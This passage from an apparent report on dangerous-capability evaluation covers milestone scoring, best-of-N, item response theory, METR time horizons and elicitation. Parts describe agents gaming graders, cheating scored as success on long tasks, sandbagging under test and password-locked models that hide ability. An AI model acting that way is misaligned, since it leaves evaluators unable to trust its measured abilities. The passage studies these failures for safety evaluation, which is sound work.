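Partial credit for easy early steps can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that many agents did well at scouting a machine but got no further, and that most progress came in the first 20 steps. If five of a task's ten checkpoints involve scouting, an agent that can only scout scores 50%. Free software already does much of this scouting, so the agent adds little to what an attacker could already do.

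Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving later steps more weight. If each scouting checkpoint counts once and each of the others counts three times, the same agent gets 25%. Li and colleagues gave little weight to simple checks that agents could see, and most of the weight to harder cases hidden from the agents. But the weights are a matter of judgment, and different weights could change which model looks more capable. Evaluators should therefore fix the weights before they see the results.

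An average also hides how progress varies between attempts. Suppose one agent always stops halfway through an attack, while another finishes half the time and otherwise fails at the first step. Both average 50% progress, but only the second can carry out the attack. AISI's charts for The Last Ones partly address this by showing the range between the worst and best attempts.

A single hard step can stop a model and leave its ability on later steps unmeasured. AISI built a second network, "Cooling Tower", to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. By May, a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.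 Evaluators could have tested the April version's industrial skills directly by starting it beyond the office computers.

Checkpoints based on one route can miss progress along another. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions, and note that such a solution may describe only one of several ways into a machine. They chose machines with a single known route, and saw no others when they read the logs. Routes are harder to predict in more realistic networks. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found routes that AISI had not deliberately placed there, so a list of expected steps would have undercounted their progress. Checkpoints that specify a result, such as "controls an administrator's account", are less likely to miss progress than those that require a particular method.

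Grading only the results is also risky, because an agent may satisfy the checks without doing the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grader only checks which places the route passes through, an agent can get credit for a driving route. The paper reports looking for such loopholes by reading logs and having other agents try to exploit the grader.

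Giving partial credit also requires deciding which checkpoints an agent reached. Reading a DeepRed log often took people several hours at first, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one AI model summarize each log and another mark the summary. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Pairs of human markers averaged 0.78. The best combination of AI models scored 0.72 against the human markers, but every combination in which Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries scored below zero. A poor summary can leave out evidence the marker needs, so evaluators should test the whole procedure against human judgment before relying on it.

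### Multiplying success rates

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method of multiplying success rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), to estimate very low chances of success on long tasks. They started agents from states in which somebody had already completed the earlier milestones, and multiplied the success rates, much as splitting methods do with the levels of a rare event.

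Estimating the success rate of each milestone separately and multiplying the results can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance of completing the task is one in 1,000. If evaluators make 100 full attempts, they have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead run each milestone 100 times, they will almost certainly see successes at every one, and the typical error in their estimate for the whole task is about 54% of the true value. They would need roughly 3,400 full attempts to get an equally accurate estimate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proved that the milestone estimate never varies more than the estimate from full attempts for the same number of runs, provided that every solution passes through all the milestones in order.

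Phuong and colleagues also used milestones to set an upper limit on the chance of completing a task when an agent never succeeded. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one such result, in which two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, failed all ten runs at each of four milestones on a task named "Implement paper". The reported limit was below one in 2,700.

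The limit is Bayesian, meaning it combines the results with a starting assumption. Phuong and colleagues assumed that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. After ten failures, the average estimate for a milestone is 1/12, and multiplying the estimates for four such milestones gives about one in 20,700. The limit is higher because the true rate has a 97.5% probability of falling below it.

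Here, 40 short runs were enough to set an upper limit on the agent's chance of success, while testing the whole task would take about 10,000 failures in a row to reach a similar limit. So few runs are enough because the method assumes that an agent must pass all four milestones and that its chances in a real attempt match those measured from prepared states. If either assumption is wrong, the true chance could be far above the limit.

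### Why the milestone method underestimates ability

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten programming, mathematics and logic tasks that agents could complete often enough for direct measurement. Each task depended on a series of earlier results. The researchers ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 on each task 100 times from start to finish, and 100 times at each milestone.

Under the first scoring rule, a full run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When every run that ended with the right final answer counted as successful, the rate was above the interval on seven of the ten.

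The table gives results for six of the tasks, including those from expert best-of-N, another of Phuong and colleagues' methods.

| Task | Right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Freon volumes | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% | 14% |
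| Modifying a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The scavenger hunt shows where the error comes from. The agent had to solve puzzles in a series of text files, each leading to the next. It gave the right final answer in 79% of full runs, but also had the right answer at every milestone in only 46%. The milestone estimate of 39% was fairly close to 46% because the method measured the chance of succeeding along the expected path and left out successes by other routes.

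Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that favored the milestone method, and they expect the error to grow in more complex work. For instance, a programmer can often fix the faults in a large program in several orders, so any fixed sequence of milestones leaves out valid solutions. It also leaves out valid solutions when an attacker can enter a network through any of a dozen machines. More capable agents may find more of these alternatives, so the method could understate ability most for the most dangerous models.

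Starting an agent from a prepared state can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate its ability. A state set up by a person may be tidier than one the agent would have reached itself, which makes the next milestone easier. It may also contain unfamiliar files or lack notes the agent would have made, which makes the milestone harder. Højmark and colleagues instead started each milestone from successful runs of the previous one, which avoids human-made states but requires at least one such run.

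They recommend adapting methods from research on rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. The milestone method already resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to prompts, moving in stages toward those that produce more severe responses.

### Expert best-of-N

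Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N when an agent could not get through a task even with milestones. At each step, the model writes several possible next actions, and the evaluators sort them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent needed. If the expert picks option *i*, the step contributes a factor of

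1 / [*i*(*i* + 1)]

which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the factors for all steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

The factor can never exceed 1/2, even on a step where every option would work. An agent that could always complete ten easy steps would get an estimate of at most one in 1,024. In the repeated-doubling task, which has eight milestones, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%. The formula produces this estimate for eight steps when the expert picks the first option every time.

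The bias is smaller on hard steps. If the options came in random order and the expert could keep looking until one worked, a step with a 10% chance of success would get an average factor of about 8%, while a step with a 90% chance would get only 47%. Most of the error in a long task can therefore come from steps the agent handles well.

Højmark and colleagues argue that a better conversion formula could not fix this. Adding a trivial step to the end of an easy task, such as printing a line of text, at least halves the estimate but hardly changes the true chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same estimate as a hard one, and no formula can convert that one number into two different success rates. The amount of help could still show evaluators where an agent struggles, but they shouldn't use it as a probability.

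### Whether a failed attempt erases progress

The limit of one in 2,700 applies to a single attempt at the whole task, but attackers can usually make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what a record of only failures implies for an attacker who has a fixed number of tries, each at a single milestone. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker must start over after a failure.

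Their main example uses the record from "Implement paper", with ten failures at each of four milestones. The aim is to keep the chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time, since

(1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025

so a rate of 8.8% at all four milestones is only just compatible with the record.

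If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Among *B* attempts, there are *B* − 3 places where such a run could end, and each has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, which can come at any point. At a success rate of 8.8%, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same record supports a limit of only ten attempts. With 169 attempts, the agent would almost certainly complete the task.

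The table shows how the limits change with the amount of testing. In every row, all the runs failed, and the risk and confidence levels are the same as before.

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts allowed if failure erases progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
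| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Increasing the runs per milestone from ten to 40 raises the limit by a factor of more than 200 if failures erase progress, but by a factor of less than four if they don't. Showing that a risk is very low may be impractical unless failures erase progress. To show that the chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed runs if every failure erases progress, and about 16 million if none does.

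The number of milestones also has a large effect on the limit evaluators can claim. Evaluators who split one hard step in two and record ten failures at each part can claim a much higher limit. This is justified only if the two parts are separate obstacles that an attacker has to overcome in order.

In a real attack, some progress usually survives a failed step. A stolen password, for example, still works unless defenders notice and change it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow for this by adding checkpoints, so that a failure erases only the progress made since the last checkpoint. With enough attempts, an attacker will almost certainly get through the short stretches between checkpoints, so evaluators should mostly test the longest stretches.

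All these limits require that no other route exists, and that the agent's chance at each milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever happened earlier. Using average rates can make the limit too low. Suppose one attacker in ten has a tool that works at both milestones of an attack, and the others have no tool that works at either. Tests of each milestone would show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the rates would give 1%, but 10% of attackers would succeed. An agent that learns from its failures can also break the second condition, because its chance on a later attempt may be higher than any rate the evaluators measured.

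Evaluators who don't know how much progress an attacker would keep should use the lower limit. On a network like The Last Ones, which has no active defenders, an agent that fails at one step can usually try again from the same place.

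## Placing models and tasks on one difficulty scale

Milestones show how far a model gets through a single task. Evaluators can also give a model many tasks, from easy to very hard, and estimate its ability from the ones it passes. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this by placing test-takers and test questions on one scale. A common version gives the chance that a model passes a task as

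*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the slope. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. The slope determines how sharply the chance changes around that point. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7.

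Suppose a dangerous task has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1. The table compares a model's chance of passing it with its average pass rate on five tasks that have the same slope and difficulties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Ability | Chance of passing the dangerous task | Average pass rate on all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 19% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 33% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% |

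If evaluators flag a model once it passes the dangerous task half the time, they flag it at ability 4. If they lower the threshold to 10%, they flag it at about 1.8, more than two units earlier. The lower threshold gives less warning on a steeper task. With a slope of 2, they flag the model only at 2.9.

### From passes and failures to an ability estimate

The values in the table's last column rise steadily from the first row, even though evaluators still grade every attempt pass/fail. So pass/fail grading of single attempts doesn't necessarily hide growth, as long as some tasks are easy enough for the model to pass.

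When all the slopes are equal, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of the five tasks and passes 25 of the 50. Its estimated ability is 2. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7, which puts its chance of passing the dangerous task between 6% and 21%. If the evaluators had run only ten attempts at the dangerous task, a model with an ability of 2 would have had a 28% chance of failing all of them.

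Tasks near a model's own level reveal the most about its ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the standard formula for how much information one attempt provides:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

An attempt provides the most information when *P* is 50%. For a model with ability 0, one attempt at the easiest of the five tasks provides as much information as 14 attempts at the dangerous one.

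An adaptive test uses this formula to choose each question based on the answers so far. In experiments by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. The advantage over random selection was mostly confined to very short tests. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

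The method can't give a finite ability estimate for a model that passes every task, because a higher ability always fits the results better. The same problem arises in reverse for a model that fails every task. Evaluators can get a finite estimate by assuming that extreme abilities are unlikely, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

### Reading off a capability level

Evaluators can also read a capability level from a graph, without fitting a logistic curve. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, plotting the success rate for each group, and finding the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset threshold, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds on 95%, 80%, 40%, 5% and 0% of attempts at difficulty levels 1 to 5. Straight lines between the points put its capability level at about 2.8 for a 50% threshold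 and about 3.9 for a 10% threshold.

The lower rate is better suited to attackers who can try repeatedly, but it is harder to measure. Between levels 3 and 4 in this example, the estimate is based on a few successes. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but recommends it because decision-makers often need one.

In 2024, METR proposed a different summary in an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm by acting autonomously. It wanted a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure of dangerous capability, so that developers could study how the score grows with computing power, forecast it, and state how far a model is from needing stronger safeguards.

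The protocol sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, *L*. They then convert it into hours:

*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

Each level counts equally, so adding tasks to one level shouldn't systematically change the score. The table shows two invented examples from the protocol.

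| Time a person needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Score (*H*) | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Model A has the higher score, but only Model B ever completes the longest tasks, which include writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. If the models were compared at a 10% success rate, Irregular's method would rank B above A. The protocol's score is a reasonable summary of general ability, but an evaluator worried about botnets also needs to see the success rates at each task length.

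METR also listed weaknesses of its own scheme. The time a person needs for a task is not a great measure of how hard the task is for a model or how dangerous success would be. In addition, no one had shown by experiment that the score rises smoothly with computing power.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also from METR, introduced the *50% time horizon*, now the best-known measure of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

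METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time that can itself affect the result. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

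ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is the slope. *P* is 50% when log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that this is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is useful because "two hours" means more to most people than an ability of 1.7.

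A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. As with the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, retries therefore help less than the average success rate suggests, unless an attacker can switch to a different task that serves the same purpose.

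The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, in which the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours, and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR judged that the best models inside companies probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. The 80% horizon matters more for an attacker who gets only one chance.

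By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

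In November, METR published a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

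### How much the hours mean

Long tasks are the most relevant to current models, but their human times are the least certain. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the time horizons. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is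 more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. A constant error is tolerable when a developer compares successive models on the same tasks, but it matters more if a safety rule refers to "a week of expert work".

Equal steps in the logarithm of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line relating the two with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

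They compared their two new statistical models with a standard version of METR's by predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. They used the Brier score, the log score and two scores that focus on the 50% and 80% horizons, each under three ways of weighting tasks. Both new models did better in all 12 comparisons. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Those models are now old, so we can learn little about the latest ones from the correction. It does show that the units can stretch or shrink along the scale, and the same could happen among tasks that take weeks.

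Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast capabilities are advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using a form of item response theory. If the index's units are smaller at the top than lower down, some of the apparent acceleration could come from the scale.

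The objection has less force when evaluators use the scale only to predict success on tasks. In a model with a single slope, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Evaluators can therefore estimate how an improvement should change the chance of completing a particular dangerous task, without claiming that intelligence itself has units. The estimate is only as good as the fit of the curve, which they can check against results.

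Companies also use continuous measures internally. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's own capability index had been rising at a steady rate, which the company cited as evidence that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty outside the kinds of work METR tests. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse when the work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

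It's not clear how much of this gap would carry over to attacks. Company research depends on knowledge of existing projects, which METR's human contractors also lack, and many research results are hard to check. A hacker usually starts with little knowledge of the target and finds out quickly whether a step worked, which is closer to METR's set-up. Planning a covert biological weapons program would probably involve much more judgment.

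Metavert cites METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were found on review to be illegitimate. Cheating that reviewers miss inflates a model's estimated time horizon, and the effect is greatest on long tasks, where there are few results.

### Borrowing strength from related tests

Small samples are a problem for any difficulty scale, because each task needs several attempts and a long task can cost hundreds of dollars per attempt. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's method for making better use of limited data. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate a model's ability on single tasks, on groups of tasks and overall at the same time. Results in one group inform the estimates for others, and the method reports how uncertain each estimate is.

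As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 40% of attempts across many hacking skills. Given how much its success rate varies between skills, this background knowledge is worth about ten attempts at a new skill, four of them successful. If the model then fails all five attempts at a new skill, its raw success rate is 0%, but the combined estimate is (0 + 4) / (5 + 10), or 27%. After 50 failures, the estimate would be 7%. The results from similar tasks keep a few failures from pulling the estimate down to zero, but they count for less as failures accumulate.

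Pooling can also hide a dangerous strength. If the model succeeds in all five attempts at the new skill, the same calculation gives 60%. That is sensible if most skills resemble one another, but it is an underestimate if the model is exceptional at this one. Evaluators should also look at unpooled results and repeat the test when the two disagree.

Luettgau and colleagues also object to treating a score as exact, so that with a threshold of 25%, a score of 24.9% counts as harmless and one of 25.1% as risky. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the true success rate is above the threshold. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts and evaluators start by treating all success rates as equally plausible. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 40% with nine successes and 68% with 11. Comparing the raw score with the threshold would change the verdict from "under" to "over",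 although the evidence has shifted only moderately. Someone still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement describes a trial on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. The agents solved many tasks either every time or never, a pattern that standard methods handle badly. A statistical model that allowed for this extra variation, and for how much reasoning each agent did, fitted the data better than simpler versions. The researchers could then estimate the effects of reasoning effort and task difficulty separately.

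### One ability or several

All the scales so far either give each model a single ability or treat a single ability as a useful summary. Some evidence supports this. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ruan and colleagues in which one underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In its own tests on 38 models, the paper calculated a factor of this kind without one benchmark, then used it to predict scores on that benchmark. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release dates.

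The remaining variation may be what matters in a dangerous capability evaluation. For example, a developer could train a model heavily on biology without changing its general score much. Irregular notes that an attack usually requires a combination of skills, and that several combinations may be sufficient. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails can't attack a large corporate network by itself, but adding even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines raises the risk dramatically. A model with a little of each skill could have the same average score as one that is very good only at phishing.

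Safety benchmarks fit a single scale much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed results from 192 models on eight benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety score can rise just because a model refuses more often. These factors mostly describe how models tend to respond rather than what they can do, so the result doesn't show that dangerous skills fit a single scale equally poorly.

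*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three things separately in 12 commercial models tested on chemical and biological misuse. It used item response theory to estimate each model's hazardous knowledge from multiple-choice questions, with a margin of error for each estimate. It also scored how well each model resisted repeated attempts to misuse it, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Across models, the correlations between these measures were weak to moderate, from about 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. If a thief copied a model's weights and removed its safeguards, the model would lose its resistance but keep its knowledge, so averaging the two scores would hide how much hazardous knowledge remained.

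### Response patterns that don't fit

A fitted scale also predicts how likely a model is to pass each task. In the example at the start of this section, a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance on the easiest task and a 12% chance on the hardest. If it often fails the easy task and passes the hard one, its pattern of results is unusual, even though its total score may look normal. Exam boards use such patterns to look for cheating or careless answers.

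Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the idea to *sandbagging*, in which a model misrepresents its usual behavior because it is being tested. They instructed models to be especially cautious under test, either on every question or only on some. The pattern check caught most cases of sandbagging on some questions. It missed most cases of sandbagging on every question, because the results looked like those of an ordinary model at a different ability level. Comparing a model's ability estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught most of those.

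These tests used safety benchmarks and models that were following an instruction. They don't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them, so a normal pattern is weak evidence that a low score is genuine. An unusual pattern also needs investigation, since a broken task, a memorized answer or a refusal could produce one. METR's 2024 protocol includes a simpler check of the same kind, in which evaluators should confirm that success rates approach 100% as tasks get easier, and read the transcripts of failed runs to learn why the model failed.

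### Past the hardest task

A fitted curve predicts a success rate for tasks of any length, including those far longer than any in the test, but these predictions quickly become speculative. In METR's figures for early 2026, the 50% horizon was 12 hours, eight times the 80% horizon of an hour and a half. On a logistic curve, that ratio determines the slope, and the success rate falls to 10% at 27 times the 50% horizon, or about 324 hours. An evaluator who applied Irregular's 10% rule would conclude that the models could occasionally do eight weeks of expert work, even though the longest tasks used to fit the curve took about 30 hours.

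Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same beyond that point. If it flattens, models may master month-long tasks soon after week-long ones, and the extrapolated curve would underestimate the danger. If it steepens, the curve would overestimate the danger.

Even within the tested range, a horizon can be a poor predictor for a single dangerous task. The Last Ones, a network task, takes a human expert 20 hours. With a 12-hour horizon and the same slope, Opus 4.6 should have completed it in about 42% of attempts, but it failed all ten. If the attempts were independent, that would happen only about once in 200 sets of ten. The network may be harder than its length suggests, or the horizon estimate may be too high, since its confidence interval extends down to 5.3 hours. But models fail some tasks near their horizon every time, and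 this may just be one of those tasks. Evaluators would need to test the model on several networks of similar difficulty to find out.

Such tasks are expensive to build, and so is timing people on them. Tasks at the top level of METR's 2024 protocol typically take 128 hours. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so timing one task at that level would take more than 500 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would probably fail.

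## Elicitation and what scoring cannot recover

All the scoring methods so far describe what a model did in a test. Two models that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities get the same score under every method, even if one would do far better with a different prompt or a bigger budget. Donoway, Joren and colleagues note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a latent ability may look just like an absent one when evaluators compare only demonstrated behavior.

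In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password could count milestones, calculate log scores or fit a difficulty scale, but the results would accurately describe the weaker model and miss the hidden ability.

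The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model showed in an evaluation and the ability a determined user could draw out of it. Evaluators can narrow the gap by changing the prompt, adding tools and agent software, allowing more computing power, removing refusals or training the model further. The meaning of a higher score depends on which of these they changed.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

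Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers on a representative set of tasks, and *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability. To test a model's French vocabulary, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not attach a French–English dictionary.

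By this definition, a higher score after a reasonable prompt reveals ability the model already had. What counts as reasonable is harder to judge in a hacking task, where one hint can contain most of the solution. METR's elicitation guidelines offer a workable test. If the same text would help on every task, such as an explanation of how the tools work, leaving it out is a flaw in the set-up. A model that fails without a hint specific to one task has a real limitation.

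Tools and scaffolding leave the model's weights unchanged, but they can supply things the weights lack, such as a debugger or a way to keep notes during a long task. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, and the higher score reflects the combined ability of the model and that software. This combined ability is the relevant measure for misuse if an attacker could get similar software. As with repeated attempts, giving a weaker model the same help shows how much the stronger one contributes.

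### Computing budget

Extra tokens don't change the weights either, so a higher score at a larger budget reveals ability that the model already had but needed more tokens to show. AISI measured this effect in several studies in 2026. The most detailed, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also used AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and for five models on The Last Ones. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long, the model summarized the earlier part and continued.

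For tasks graded pass/fail, they plotted

*S*(*t*) = share of attempts that had succeeded by the time they had used *t* tokens

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The model's score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. Evaluators who run the attempts once with the largest budget can calculate the score for every smaller budget without further runs. The smaller-budget scores may be slightly too low, because an agent told it had fewer tokens might have solved the task with fewer.

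The table shows how much the six models gained on average when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above the usual one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
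| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The programming tests gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers calculated its slope at the cap:

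slope = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope of the score against the logarithm of the token budget gives the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. A slope below one point was counted as nearly flat. If a score rises from 42% at 25 million tokens to 45% at 50 million, the slope is about ten points, so the last score is a lower bound on the model's ability. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

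*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports AISI's joint work with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A 10 million cap would have missed those successes. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At a steady rate, each doubling would add about 5.4 points. If a model counted as dangerous at a 20% success rate, this one would qualify at around 14 million tokens, so its classification would depend on a cap that the evaluators might have chosen to save money.

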